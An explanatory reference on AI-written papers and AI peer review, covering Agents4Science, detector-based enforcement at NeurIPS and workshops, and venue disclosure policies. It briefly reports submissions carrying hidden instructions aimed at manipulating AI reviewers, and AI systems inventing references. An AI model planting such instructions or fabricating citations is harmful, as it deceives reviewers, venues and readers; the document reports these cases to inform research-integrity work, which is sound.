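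*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes a conference that received 315 submissions and desk-rejected 62 as incomplete. Three LLMs reviewed each of the other 253 and scored it on NeurIPS's scale from 1 to 6. Each of the 79 papers with an average score of at least 4 went to a human expert, who did not see the AI reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers, 19% of the complete submissions.

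The three LLMs had very different standards, although they worked from the same instructions.

| LLM reviewer | Average score, all 253 papers | Average gap from the human expert's score, 79 papers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.0 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.23 | 2.73 |

If Gemini gave a paper 6 in the first round, the paper could reach a human expert even if the other two reviewers each gave it a 3, which leans towards rejection. Gemini called one paper "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", but the human expert thought its experiments were either incomplete or cherry-picked. The human stage could correct overly generous reviews like this one, but it couldn't recover any good papers that the LLMs had rejected, because no expert read the 174 papers they turned down.

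Authors also had to declare how much of the work AI had done at each of four stages, from forming the hypothesis to writing the manuscript. AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. That works out to acceptance rates of about 12% for these almost fully automated papers and 21% for the others. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers had more human involvement. That may be right, but only about seven of the almost fully automated papers were accepted, so the gap could easily be due to chance. There was also almost no gap for papers in which AI did more than half of the work at every stage, which made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers.

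In 56% of the complete submissions, software that searched the web for every cited title failed to find at least one. Some of these will be false alarms, which similar software also produced at ICLR, but several authors admitted that their AI systems had invented references. Authors also complained about faulty code, exaggerated conclusions and unoriginal ideas. Two submissions contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers accepted neither.

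Agents4Science shows that AI systems in 2025 could produce some papers that experts found worthwhile. An economics professor called a simulation of job markets "really interesting" and its results well supported. Agents4Science doesn't show how these papers would have done against papers written by humans, because they didn't compete with any.

### Machine-written papers at an ordinary workshop

Most papers written by AI reach reviewers without disclosure. The most complete evidence on how reviewers judge them comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which covers research into the inner workings of neural networks. It received 143 submissions at ICML 2024, 320 at NeurIPS 2025 and 801 at ICML 2026, seven months later. The workshop's program chairs ran every submission and review through Pangram's text detector in chunks and measured the share of chunks in each text that it flagged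 as AI-generated.

The detector measures writing style, not who did the research, so the results apply to machine-written papers in general, including those about experiments that people ran.

Papers with much of their text flagged as AI-written had a much lower acceptance rate than papers that read as human-written. Over 90% of the workshop's spotlight papers had less than a quarter of their text flagged. Rejected and desk-rejected papers had the most flagged text, and the other groups fell in between. Lack of space doesn't explain the rejections, because the venue had room for about 200 posters and the chairs accepted other papers of sufficient quality as virtual posters.

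Part of the pattern results from how the chairs chose papers to desk-reject. Before reviewing began, they used the detector to find heavily flagged abstracts, and separate software to find fabricated references. One of them read every paper that either check had picked out, and they desk-rejected 59 whose abstracts were incomprehensible or whose references were egregiously fabricated. The desk-rejected group was therefore bound to contain a lot of machine-written text. This selection problem doesn't apply to the papers that went to reviewers, or to the spotlights.

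Differences in who submitted may explain some of the rest. Papers with a single author rose from 9% of submissions in 2024 to 24% in 2026, which accounts for more than a quarter of the workshop's growth. The share of submissions from people who were first author on several papers rose from 6% to 19%, and one person was first author on six. Papers from both groups had more flagged text than average. If many of these authors were inexperienced or in a hurry, their papers might have done poorly whoever wrote the prose. Reviewers may also have marked papers down for sounding like an LLM. But the chairs, who are experts in the field, often read an abstract three times and still couldn't tell what it claimed, so unfair prejudice against the style is unlikely to be the only reason for the low marks.

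These results are consistent with the AI Scientist's success, because its team discarded manuscripts until it had three worth submitting. Many people who submitted to the workshop evidently didn't screen their papers this way.

In 2024, almost all of the workshop's reviews read as human-written. In 2026, half had at least one chunk flagged as AI-written, and 17% were flagged from start to finish. AI reviews gave AI-written papers an average recommendation of 3.82, compared with 3.08 from human-written reviews.

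To check whether that gap arose because the AI reviews happened to be of better papers, the chairs compared human-written and AI reviews of the same paper, using the 24 machine-written papers that had at least one of each. The AI reviews gave scores 1.38 points higher on average, and their ratings were also higher on all four components. In a panel of three, replacing one human-written review with an AI review would raise the average score by almost half a point.

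The comparison is small, and it can't establish that LLMs favour LLM prose. AI reviews may be more generous to every paper, and all 24 papers were machine-written, so there were no human-written papers to compare them with. Reviewers who hand their reviewing to an LLM may also be less expert or less willing to criticise. Whatever the cause, machine-written papers would probably have done even worse at this workshop if people had written all the reviews.

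### Mathematics released without a panel

In mathematics, AI developers have bypassed conference review. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 problems. At four reviews per manuscript, they would have needed 2,888 reviews. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it solved or made progress on roughly 9% of them. Knowing how many problems the model was given makes this result easier to interpret than the AI Scientist's success rate of one in three, which leaves out discarded attempts.

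*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (Retraction Watch, 2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts (0.4%) within a day because of errors. This figure does not measure the error rate, since nobody could have read 722 mathematics papers in a day.

A proof checker such as Lean could do much of that reading for proofs written in a form it can process. Fatigue and elegant prose don't affect it, and it settles the correctness of the statement it has checked far more reliably than a panel of reviewers could. Machine learning has no equivalent tool for checking experiments. A program could have confirmed every calculation in the AI Scientist's paper without detecting that the test data overlapped with the training data.

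People still have to compare the formal statement with the paper's claim, because a correct proof can prove something slightly different, for instance if a definition leaves out the difficult cases. Lean also accepts both trivial and famous results, so it doesn't help a reader with 372 problems decide where to start.

A checker also can't show whose ideas a proof uses, or whether its authors have followed other academic norms. In August 2026, mathematicians complained about academic standards in earlier OpenAI results. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company takes responsibility for the results' correctness and meets the standards expected of human mathematicians. The company planned small updates to the paper. One critic, Fournier-Facio, argued that a company taking full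 part in high-level research should follow the same academic rules as everyone else.

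## What authors must disclose, and who answers for the text

OpenAI's spokesperson promised that the company would answer for its mathematical results, but conferences want that promise from a named person. They can require authors to name only people as authors, take responsibility for everything in the paper, and disclose how they used AI. These three duties are easy to confuse because most policies cover them all in a few lines, but a venue can impose the first two without the third. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML bars LLMs from authorship and holds authors responsible for any text an AI tool generates, but it only encourages them to explain notable uses of AI in their research.

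### Why an LLM cannot be an author

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) is a learned society that publishes the proceedings of many computer science conferences. Its authorship policy (ACM, 2023) requires each author to be an identifiable human being, to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and to take full responsibility for the published work. ACM drew partly on the definition of authorship used by the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals and publishers.

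An LLM obviously fails the first test, but venues have that test because of the third. Springer says, in a passage reprinted in *Top 100 Publishers’ Author Guidelines on Generative Artificial Intelligence*, that authorship brings accountability, "which cannot be effectively applied to LLMs". In practice, accountability means someone has to act when a paper goes wrong. If a reader can't reproduce a graph, an author should be able to find the data and explain or correct the graph. If the author invented the data, the venue can retract the paper and ban the author. An LLM can generate an explanation on request, but it may have no record of the original work, and a ban would not affect it.

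Some human authors can't answer for their work either. ACM's 2023 policy lets a researcher who dies before publication remain an author, with the family's permission. But that person must already have met the authorship criteria, and usually has living co-authors who can answer questions. A company is a better candidate for authorship than an LLM because it can investigate a complaint and face consequences for a mistake. ACM excluded companies too, because it did not permit collective authorship.

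ICLR and ACM differ on who counts as the author of a paper produced entirely by AI. ICLR's policy for 2026 requires a human author "for accountability" even in the extreme case where an LLM produces all of the research. That person might have done little more than start the system and check the output. ACM's 2023 criteria require a substantial intellectual contribution, which such a person probably would not have made, so the paper would have no eligible author.

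ICLR's answer is more practical, but it makes the author a guarantor, who answers for the paper without necessarily having done the research. Hiring committees still treat a name on a paper as a sign that the person had the ideas and did the work. If venues accept guarantors as authors, they need another way to tell readers who did the research, which is one of the better reasons to require disclosure.

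### Responsibility for every sentence

A venue can hold authors responsible for a false claim without knowing whether a person or an LLM wrote it, because the evidence is in the paper itself. ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers* for 2027 applies this principle to plagiarism as well as false claims. The organisers of SIGCSE TS, ACM's computer science education conference, will consider desk-rejecting any paper with fabricated references, according to the conference's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*.

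It is less clear how co-authors should share the blame. Under ACM's 2023 policy, each author is fully responsible for all the content, but "not all authors will necessarily be held equally accountable". ICML is stricter. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, warn that a single abusive submission, including low-quality AI-generated content, may lead ICML to reject every paper by any of its authors, even those who knew nothing about the abuse. If one student is careless, a group leader with ten submissions could lose all ten, and the leader's co-authors on those papers would lose them too.

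That is harsh on the other students, but it gives group leaders a strong reason to read what goes out under their names, which is presumably the point. Alcides Fonseca, writing in the mailing-list discussion that Stephanie Balzer started, would rather have authors state who was responsible for which part, as they already do in many life-science papers. A venue could then punish the right person, if the authors had described their roles honestly.

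Responsibility alone is a weak safeguard because authors face consequences only for errors that somebody finds. Software can find a reference that doesn't exist, but finding a subtle flaw in an experiment takes an attentive reviewer. The NeurIPS experiments suggest that any one reviewer notices only a small part of a paper's flaws. Disclosure might help reviewers know where to look.

### One paper under different rules

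The researcher in the first test case above ran every experiment, then had an LLM write the paper from her notes and tables. If she has also checked every sentence, whether she must disclose the LLM's drafting depends on where she submits.

The NeurIPS handbook for 2026 requires main-track authors to describe their use of AI only if it is an important, original or non-standard part of the method. NeurIPS was more explicit in 2025, when it told authors they did not need to declare an LLM used only for writing, editing or formatting.

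ACM's 2023 policy required authors to disclose fully any content that generative AI had created, but exempted spelling and grammar checks and translation. Under the new policy, which ACM FAccT (2026) dates to May 2026, authors no longer have to disclose help with writing. They must instead describe in detail, in the methods section, any AI use in the research that bears directly on the conclusions. Our researcher therefore doesn't have to disclose that an LLM helped with her prose, but if it also drew her graphs, she must report that.

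Individual ACM conferences can be stricter. FAccT, which covers fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, bans LLM-generated text from its 2027 papers. Authors may use AI for grammar, fluency and formatting if they disclose it, and must include an AI-use statement even if they used none. The NeurIPS position paper track also required an AI-use statement in 2026, and authors had to attest that they had followed its rule on human-written prose. Disclosing the AI-written text would not make our researcher's paper acceptable at either venue.

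Journals mostly settled on disclosure early. In January 2023, *Nature* asked authors to document LLM use in the methods or acknowledgements, while *Science* banned AI-generated text. *Science* reversed its ban that November and began requiring detailed disclosure, including the full prompts. COPE and the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, also told authors in 2023 to disclose AI help with writing.

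The table runs roughly from the most permissive rule to the strictest.

| Venue | What authors must declare | The paper an LLM drafted from notes |
|---|---|---|
| ICML 2026 | Nothing, though ICML encourages them to explain notable uses in the research | No disclosure needed |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | AI that is an important, original or non-standard part of the method | No disclosure needed |
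| ACM, since May 2026 | AI use in the research, in the methods section | No disclosure needed for the prose |
| ICLR 2027 | AI use in a list of research tasks, in a compulsory section | Section compulsory; ICLR only recommends mentioning the drafting |
| ICLR 2026 | Any LLM use, in the paper and on the submission form | Must disclose |
| COPE and ICMJE, 2023 | AI help with writing as well as research | Must disclose |
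| *Nature* and *Science*, 2023 | LLM use; *Science* also wants the prompts | Must disclose |
| NeurIPS 2026, position papers | How they used AI, with an attestation | Breaks the rule even with disclosure |
| ACM FAccT 2027 | Whether and how they used AI in writing | Breaks the rule even with disclosure |

The ICLR 2027 rule is the most detailed and the easiest to misread. Every paper must have an AI-use section, which does not count towards the page limit. But ICLR requires authors to disclose AI use for some research tasks and only recommends it for others. The second group includes "draft parts of a research paper", so our researcher could comply without mentioning that an LLM wrote her paper.

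A researcher who has an LLM draft her discussion section might still have to disclose it, because interpreting results is on the list of uses that must be disclosed. If she gives the LLM only a table, it is likely to interpret the results as well as write the prose. She can leave the drafting out of her disclosure if her notes already say what each result means, but probably not if they contain only numbers.

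The next table applies three of the rules to individual tasks. NeurIPS and ACM don't name every task, so some entries are based on their general criteria.

| What the LLM did | NeurIPS 2026, main track | ICLR 2027 | ACM, since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improved the readability of the text | Not required | Recommended | Not required |
| Drafted part of the paper | Not required | Recommended | Not required |
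| Translated the paper | Not required | Required | Not required |
| Wrote routine code for an experiment | Not required | Recommended | Required |
| Made a graph of the main results | Not required unless the method was unusual | Recommended | Required |
| Supplied a key step in a proof | Required if important to the approach | Required | Required |

ICLR's treatment of translation seems backwards. A mathematician who writes a complete paper in French and has an LLM translate it must disclose this, at least if "assist with translation" covers the manuscript itself. A colleague who has an LLM turn rough English notes into a paper need not, although the LLM contributed far more to that paper. ACM's rule has the opposite weakness of giving the same exemption to an author who used an LLM to correct some commas and to one who wrote no prose at all.

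The three venues come closest to agreeing on the case of the proof. A reader checking a proof has good reason to care where its central step came from, and it would be misleading for the authors to take credit for finding it.

### What reviewers could do with a statement

Ralf Jung, another contributor to the mailing-list discussion, argues that LLMs and people make different kinds of mistakes, so a reviewer who can't check a whole formal argument could use a disclosure to choose which parts to check. This works best when the disclosure is specific, such as "An LLM proved Lemma 4 and we checked it by hand." A statement like "we used AI to improve the writing" doesn't help the reviewer choose.

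The argument may also weaken as AI improves. If LLMs become less likely than people to make algebraic slips, a reviewer who concentrates on the AI-written steps will be checking the ones less likely to contain them. Fonseca points out that LLMs already help some authors produce machine-checked proofs in reasonable time, and suggests that readers should perhaps trust such papers more. A statement of what the authors verified, and how, would be useful whether or not LLMs improve this much. ICLR's sample statement for 2027 includes this kind of detail, such as that two authors tested the LLM-generated code.

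The argument for disclosure based on credit is simpler. ICLR based its 2026 rule on a principle in its code of ethics that researchers must acknowledge all contributions to their work. Acknowledging an LLM's contribution benefits other people rather than the LLM. A student who spent six months finding a proof competes for jobs with one whose LLM found it overnight, and an employer may want to know the difference. The argument is much weaker for prose, because few researchers owe their reputations to their writing, and many have long relied on supervisors or paid editors to improve it.

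Organisers also want to learn how researchers use AI. ICLR hopes its 2027 statements will inform the whole community, but reviewers don't need to see them for that purpose. In 2025 NeurIPS asked authors to report their use of LLMs for writing in a separate survey, which could give organisers similar data without affecting scores.

### The price of being honest

Fonseca asks whether a venue would desk-reject a paper, or reviewers would trust it less, if its authors acknowledged that LLMs had written the experimental code, analysed the results and produced the manuscript. If neither would happen, he sees no reason to require the acknowledgement, but if either would, authors have a reason to hide their use of LLMs.

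Jung's argument offers a partial way out of this dilemma, since a statement can change where reviewers look without changing the standard they apply. But reviewers are unlikely to keep the two completely separate. In *The transparency dilemma* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report 13 experiments in which people consistently placed less trust in someone who disclosed using AI than in someone who did not. This held whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. Participants judged investment funds and people such as professors, managers and analysts, so the effect may differ in size for research papers. But reviewers already have a reputation for disliking AI-written prose, and it would be surprising if disclosure did not lower their trust at all.

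Schilke and Reimann also found that trust fell further when a third party exposed the AI use than when people admitted it themselves, so someone who expects to be caught is better off disclosing it.

A short calculation shows how likely detection must be. Let *p* be a paper's chance of acceptance if its authors say nothing and nobody notices, *d* the amount by which disclosure lowers that chance, and *q* the probability that the venue catches the omission and rejects the paper. Authors who disclose have a chance of *p* − *d*. Those who conceal have a chance of *p*(1 − *q*). Disclosure is the better bet only if

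*q* > *d*/*p*.

If a paper has a 25% chance of acceptance and disclosure lowers that by five percentage points, the venue has to catch more than one concealer in five to make disclosure the better choice. If disclosure lowers the chance by only one point, catching one in 25 is enough. A venue can therefore encourage honesty by improving detection or by reducing the disadvantage of disclosing, and the second is probably easier. Harsher penalties, such as rejecting an author's other papers, also lower the required detection rate, but they do more damage when the venue accuses the wrong person. Many authors will disclose simply because the rules tell them to.

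These rules burden some researchers more than others. In the same mailing-list discussion, Anitha Gollamudi notes that AI tools especially help non-native English speakers, and worries that rules aimed at generated papers will affect them too. ICLR's requirement to disclose translation also weakens double-blind review. A reviewer who reads that an LLM translated the paper learns that its authors probably don't work in English, and a reviewer prejudiced against foreign authors could then mark the paper down.

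One remedy would be for the organisers to show reviewers only the statements about research and withhold those about writing. This would preserve most of the benefit Jung describes, because errors in experiments and proofs matter far more than who or what wrote a paragraph. It would disappoint reviewers such as Balzer, who suggested putting the declaration on the submission form and said she would like to see it when reviewing.

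### How often authors disclose

The largest study of disclosure suggests that very few researchers disclose their use of AI. In *Academic journals' AI policies fail to curb the surge in AI-assisted academic writing* (2025), He and Bu examined more than 5,000 journals and found that about 70% had adopted AI policies, most of which required disclosure. Signs of AI writing increased at a similar rate in journals with and without a policy. They also searched the full text of about 75,000 papers published since 2023, of which 76 (0.1%) explicitly disclosed AI use.

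The 0.1% understates the disclosure rate among AI users, because many of the authors counted won't have used AI. If a fifth of them had, the rate among users would still be only about 0.5%. Some may have disclosed in a cover letter that readers never see, and others may have used AI only for corrections that their journal exempted. Even with generous allowances for both, most authors who used AI probably ignored the rules or didn't know about them.

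Authors seem to disclose far more often when a form asks them directly. The position paper track's chairs published enough about their enforcement for a rough estimate of how many did. When they ran the text detector on passages of about 100 words, it flagged at least half of the text in 62% of the 969 submissions, or about 600 papers. NeurIPS reports that the chairs took action against 279 papers with at least 80% of their text flagged, which leaves about 325. The chairs rejected only 22 papers under a separate rule for those with at least half of their text flagged whose authors had denied using AI or declared nothing.

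If the chairs applied the rule to every such paper, more than nine in ten authors in this group had declared some use of AI, far above 0.1%. The comparison isn't fair, since the position track's authors were submitting in 2026, mostly work about AI, and had to fill in the statement. But it suggests that much of the nondisclosure in journals happens because nobody asks authors at the right moment.

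Authors who declare that they used AI may still leave out much of that use. All of these authors had to attest that they had used AI only for copy-editing or similar peripheral work, but the detector's results suggest that many of the attestations were false or relied on a broad definition of copy-editing. The chairs concluded that "relying on author declarations is insufficient" because so many papers appeared to break the rule.

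No conference appears to have tested directly whether an AI-use statement lowers a paper's scores. A conference could easily do this by showing the statement to a random half of each paper's reviewers and comparing the two groups' ratings. ICLR 2027 will release its submissions after 9 December, which should at least let researchers compare scores with what authors declared. The result will be hard to interpret, because authors who declare heavy AI use may also have written worse papers.

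### When everyone uses AI

A general co-chair of RecSys 2027, ACM's conference on recommender systems, makes the fullest case against disclosure in *ACM’s New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026). The co-chair thinks ACM should also drop its remaining disclosure requirement for research, and predicts that in ten years a note about AI-written code will look as odd as a note about using a spell checker. AI is already built into code editors, search engines, reference managers and spreadsheets, so authors may not know when they have used it.

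The co-chair's point about uninformative statements is sound, even though the co-chair openly advocates automating research. If 95% of papers state that the authors used AI, a reviewer learns almost nothing about a particular paper from the statement. Only a missing statement would be informative, mainly because the reviewer might suspect a lie.

The co-chair instead wants a record of how the authors reached each result. For research that relies heavily on AI, this would include the prompts, the versions of the code, the experiments that failed and the results that the authors or their AI system discarded. Readers could then see, for instance, how many manuscripts the AI Scientist's team discarded before submitting three, which they couldn't learn from a statement such as "AI generated this paper".

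Keeping records takes work, and reviewers, who don't have to read even the supplementary material, won't read thousands of lines of logs. Logs are more useful for investigating a paper that somebody has already questioned. An AI system can also generate a convincing log of experiments that never took place, so a record is more credible if a third party, such as a code-hosting service, dated each entry when it was made.

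The co-chair ends the post by disclosing that an AI wrote most of it from a detailed prompt and a set of attached papers, and that the job took about an hour instead of a day or more. Readers may well find this the most useful paragraph in the post, because they learn what the AI worked from and how much time a person spent on the result. ACM would not require either disclosure for the prose of a research paper.

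## How venues try to prove that a rule was broken

Records of how authors produced a paper are also useful when organisers suspect a breach of the rules. What organisers have to prove depends on what they prohibited. Anyone can check a finished paper for fabricated references, but a rule against AI-written prose, like the one for the NeurIPS position paper track in 2026, concerns what the authors did on their own computers before submitting.

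| Evidence | What it shows | Who can check it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated reference | Nobody checked that citation | Anyone who searches for the title | Papers with accurate references |
| Leftover chatbot text | Nobody read that passage properly | Any reader | Papers that someone proofread |
| High detector score | The wording resembles LLM output | Anyone with the same version of the detector | LLM text that the detector doesn't recognise |
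| Version history | How the text developed | The organisers, if the authors kept one | Work done outside the recorded document |
| Conversation with the authors | Whether they understand the paper | Whoever talks to them | Authors who understand a paper that an LLM wrote |

### The NeurIPS position paper case

The chairs of the NeurIPS position track ran all 969 submissions through Pangram's text detector to check whether authors had used AI only for copy-editing, as they had attested. Pangram agreed not to keep the papers. NeurIPS published the chairs' method and decisions in June.

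By default, Pangram splits a paper into windows of 250 to 350 words and estimates the probability that each window contains AI-generated text. It flags a window if the probability is above 0.75. The paper's score is the percentage of windows flagged, so a paper can score 100% even if people wrote some of the text in every window. Extracting clean text from a paper is also difficult. When Pangram analysed ICLR papers, ordinary extraction software mishandled line numbers and tables. Pangram also had to remove some formatting that LLMs tend to favour, because the formatting alone might have caused false positives.

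On this first run, 273 papers (28.2%) scored 100%. That surprised the chairs, who knew of audits that put Pangram's false positive rate below 0.1%. They compared the submissions with papers from other years and venues, including ACM's FAccT conference, which publishes work in a similar style.

| Venue and year | All text flagged | 90% or more flagged | Half or more flagged | Papers tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
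| NeurIPS position track 2026 | 28.2% | 42.7% | 70.5% | 971 |
| NeurIPS position track 2025 | 8.2% | 11.9% | 28.5% | 536 |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2026 | 2.1% | 9.3% | 43.7% | 996 |
| NeurIPS datasets track 2025 | 0.4% | 0.8% | 5.6% | 996 |
| FAccT 2025 | None | 1.0% | 1.0% | 204 |
| FAccT 2022 | None | None | None | 159 |

The FAccT 2022 papers appeared before ChatGPT, so any flag would almost certainly have been a mistake. Pangram didn't flag as much as half the text in any of them, which is good evidence that the style of such papers doesn't trigger the detector by itself. But 159 papers are too few to confirm a false positive rate of 0.1%, because zero errors in 159 is compatible with a true rate of up to 2.3%, or 22 papers in 969. The 2022 papers also couldn't have been copy-edited with ChatGPT, a use the position track allowed in 2026.

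The chairs worried that the default windows were too long. Suppose a 6,000-word paper is split into 20 windows of 300 words, and an LLM wrote 100 words in each. If 100 words are enough to flag a window, the paper scores 100%, although people wrote two-thirds of it. With 100-word windows that line up with the LLM's passages, it would score 33%.

Shorter windows also give the detector less text to analyze. To measure how much this would weaken detection, the chairs had ChatGPT generate ten position papers and scored them with each window size.

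| Window size | Average score of the ten generated papers | Generated papers scoring 90% or more | Submissions scoring 90% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250–350 words | 100% | 10 | 42.7% |
| About 100 words | 91% | 7 | 12.7% |
| About 50 words | 61.8% | 0 | – |

They chose 100 words, which let some fully generated papers score below 90% but made it less likely that a whole paper would be flagged because of a few AI-written sentences.

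Next they tested different uses of AI. They took a random 100-word passage from each of ten FAccT 2022 papers and had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 perform the ten tasks in the table of LLM uses near the start of this reference, from proofreading to writing a new passage. Pangram flagged none of the passages with permissible edits, but flagged those where the use was clearly impermissible. It never flagged a passage when GPT-5.5 wrote only the last fifth or less.

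These results support the chairs' approach, but ten passages per task is a very small test, and zero flags in ten is compatible with a true flag rate of up to 31%. The chairs' written summary also doesn't give separate results for borderline uses, such as translation and heavy copy-editing, where a mistake is most likely.

The chairs then set their thresholds, using the scores from 100-word windows.

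| Score | Further condition | Papers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had another desk-rejected paper, or several solo papers with at least one above 80% | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | The authors denied using AI or declared nothing | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to just under 90% | None | 123 | Asked for evidence |

They rejected 178 papers, 18.4% of the total, and did not normally allow appeals. Another 12.7% faced rejection unless their authors could show substantial human work.

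The published counts don't obviously match. In the table of window sizes, 123 papers (12.7% of submissions) scored 90% or more, but only 77 appear in the row for that score. The other 46 may be among the 79 papers in the next row, if the chairs listed papers there whenever the further condition applied. Otherwise, 46 papers with very high scores were not rejected, which seems unlikely. Oddly, 123 is also the number of papers for which evidence was requested, all of which scored below 90%. The chairs don't explain this match, which may be a coincidence or an error in one of the tables.

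### Version histories and the missing appeal results

For each of the 123 papers, the authors had until 15 June, less than two weeks, to send a link to an online copy with its version history. They had to mark the last draft before they used AI, the draft just after the AI's biggest edits, and the submitted version. They also had to show that the AI had added no new substance and that people had checked its edits.

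A draft history is much better evidence than a detector score because it bears directly on whether the rule was broken. A complete argument in the first draft shows that the authors had worked out their ideas before an LLM reworded them. But many honest authors can't supply such a history. Someone who writes in an offline editor may have only the final file. Someone who revised one paragraph at a time with an LLM has no draft from before the LLM was used, although the chairs class that way of working as borderline. The policy that authors had agreed to also didn't mention keeping drafts. The chairs expect such audit trails to become standard, and future authors will know to keep them.

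The chairs do not appear to have published the outcome of the appeals, which would have been the best available test of the detector on real submissions. If 60 of the 123 papers had turned out to comply, that would have shown the thresholds were too low. If only two had, the chairs' confidence would have looked justified, though some innocent authors would probably have withdrawn without appealing or lost their appeals for lack of records.

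### How many honest authors a detector accuses

A small false positive rate can still produce many false accusations at a large venue. The table shows how many papers a detector would wrongly flag if every author had followed the rules.

| False positive rate | 969 papers (position track) | 19,525 papers (ICLR 2026) | 60,000 papers (unofficial count for ICLR 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2 | 4 | 12 |
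| 0.1% | 1 | 20 | 60 |
| 1% | 10 | 195 | 600 |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the position track would wrongly flag about one paper. If that paper was among the 178 rejected, more than 99% of the rejections were still correct. Even at this low rate, ICLR would flag 60 papers whose authors had broken no rule.

The share of accusations that are wrong also depends on how many authors break the rule. Let *b* be the share of papers that break it, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* its false positive rate. The share of flagged papers that are innocent is

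*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *sb*]

Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of papers that follow the rule and catches 70% of those that break it, the share of generated papers that scored at least 90% in the chairs' test. If 30% of papers break the rule, about one accusation in 300 is wrong. If only 1% do, about one in eight is. The same detector can therefore work well at a venue with many machine-written papers but lead to unfair accusations at a venue with few.

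Independent tests suggest that Pangram's false positive rate on old human text is very low. Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, tested 5,000 abstracts published in *PNAS* between 2009 and 2018 with the version that NeurIPS used. Pangram flagged one (0.02%), though the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.11%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that a newer version, Pangram 4, flagged two of 20,100 web pages from a control period. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), Pangram flagged none of 200 human texts, but a sample that small can't rule out a rate of nearly 2%.

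Pangram also compares well with its competitors. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), an audit of four detectors, proposes that institutions first set the false positive rate they can tolerate, such as 0.5%, and then compare detectors at that rate. According to Chicago Booth, its researchers found that only Pangram met their standard on text from all four LLMs tested. They recommend regular audits because detectors and LLMs keep changing.

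In *Pangram is not an oracle*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects to how the company advertises such results. It reported only missed AI text in one case study and only false positives in another, although a detector can get a perfect score on either measure by giving every text the same label. She is especially suspicious of a report of no false positives in 25,996 student essays, because perfect results often mean that test data leaked into the training data or that something else went wrong. At the rate found for the web pages, that many essays would produce two or three errors on average and none about 7% of the time, so the result is a little lucky but not impossible. She is still right that a low false positive rate on one kind of text doesn't automatically carry over to another.

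### Why edited text is harder to judge

The tests above all used text that probably had no AI involvement. Pangram likewise checks its false positive rate on conference papers from before 2022. This is a sensible way to find text that people certainly wrote, but many authors who obey a rule like the position track's now have an LLM polish their drafts, and the venue needs to know how often the detector flags those drafts.

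Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested this on 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. They had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each abstract and, separately, write a new abstract from the article. They then scored all the abstracts with Pangram 3.2, a slightly older version than the one NeurIPS used.

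| Text | 2013–2015 papers flagged | 2023–2025 papers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0.0% | 14.9% |
| Original abstract, polished by the LLM | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| New abstract, written by the LLM from the article | 97.4% | 97.3% |

The first column is more informative because the originals can't have been written with LLMs. Pangram flagged none of them, but it flagged nearly two-thirds after the LLM polished them. It was evidently detecting the LLM's wording, as it is built to do. A venue can't use it to determine whether the ideas came from the author.

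These results look very different from the chairs' test, in which Pangram flagged no permissible edits, probably mainly because Karr and colleagues asked the LLM to improve the prose and make it sound more human, not just to correct grammar. Under the chairs' classification, that would be borderline, because it is closer to heavy copy-editing than to proofreading. Karr and colleagues also counted a text as flagged at a probability of 0.5 instead of 0.75, but raising their threshold to 0.6 hardly changed the result for recent abstracts. Their figures show that a text can get a very high score even when the statement "we used AI only for editing" is true, but they don't show that Pangram flags texts in which an LLM only corrected the punctuation.

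The flagged originals from 2023 to 2025 are harder to interpret. Pangram flagged 2% of the original chemistry abstracts from those years but 27% of the theology ones. It flagged none of the older theology abstracts, so the field's style can't fully explain the difference. Many of the recent authors had presumably used an LLM, but some may have picked up its typical phrases from reading LLM prose, and the scores alone can't separate the two groups.

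Even human editing can change a detector's output. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) compared 135,389 manuscripts by non-native English speakers with versions corrected by professional editors. Among manuscripts from before 2023, editing raised the false positive rate of the detector Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of another detector, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. Scores tended to change more when the editor had made more changes. The study covered 13 detectors, some of which barely responded to editing, but Pangram wasn't among them. The results are a reason to test Pangram on edited manuscripts, but they don't show that it fails on them.

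The risk of false positives also depends on how a venue treats partly flagged text. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found few false positives in essays from before ChatGPT when it counted only those that Pangram or GPTZero, a rival detector, labelled as AI, but a much higher rate when it also counted those labelled "mixed".

A rough calculation shows how much edited text could raise the false positive rate. Suppose that all authors comply, half of them have an LLM polish their papers, and the detector flags 5% of polished papers and 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is then 2.55%, or about 25 papers in 969 and 1,530 in 60,000. The 5% is only an assumption, but the chairs' ten passages can't rule it out.

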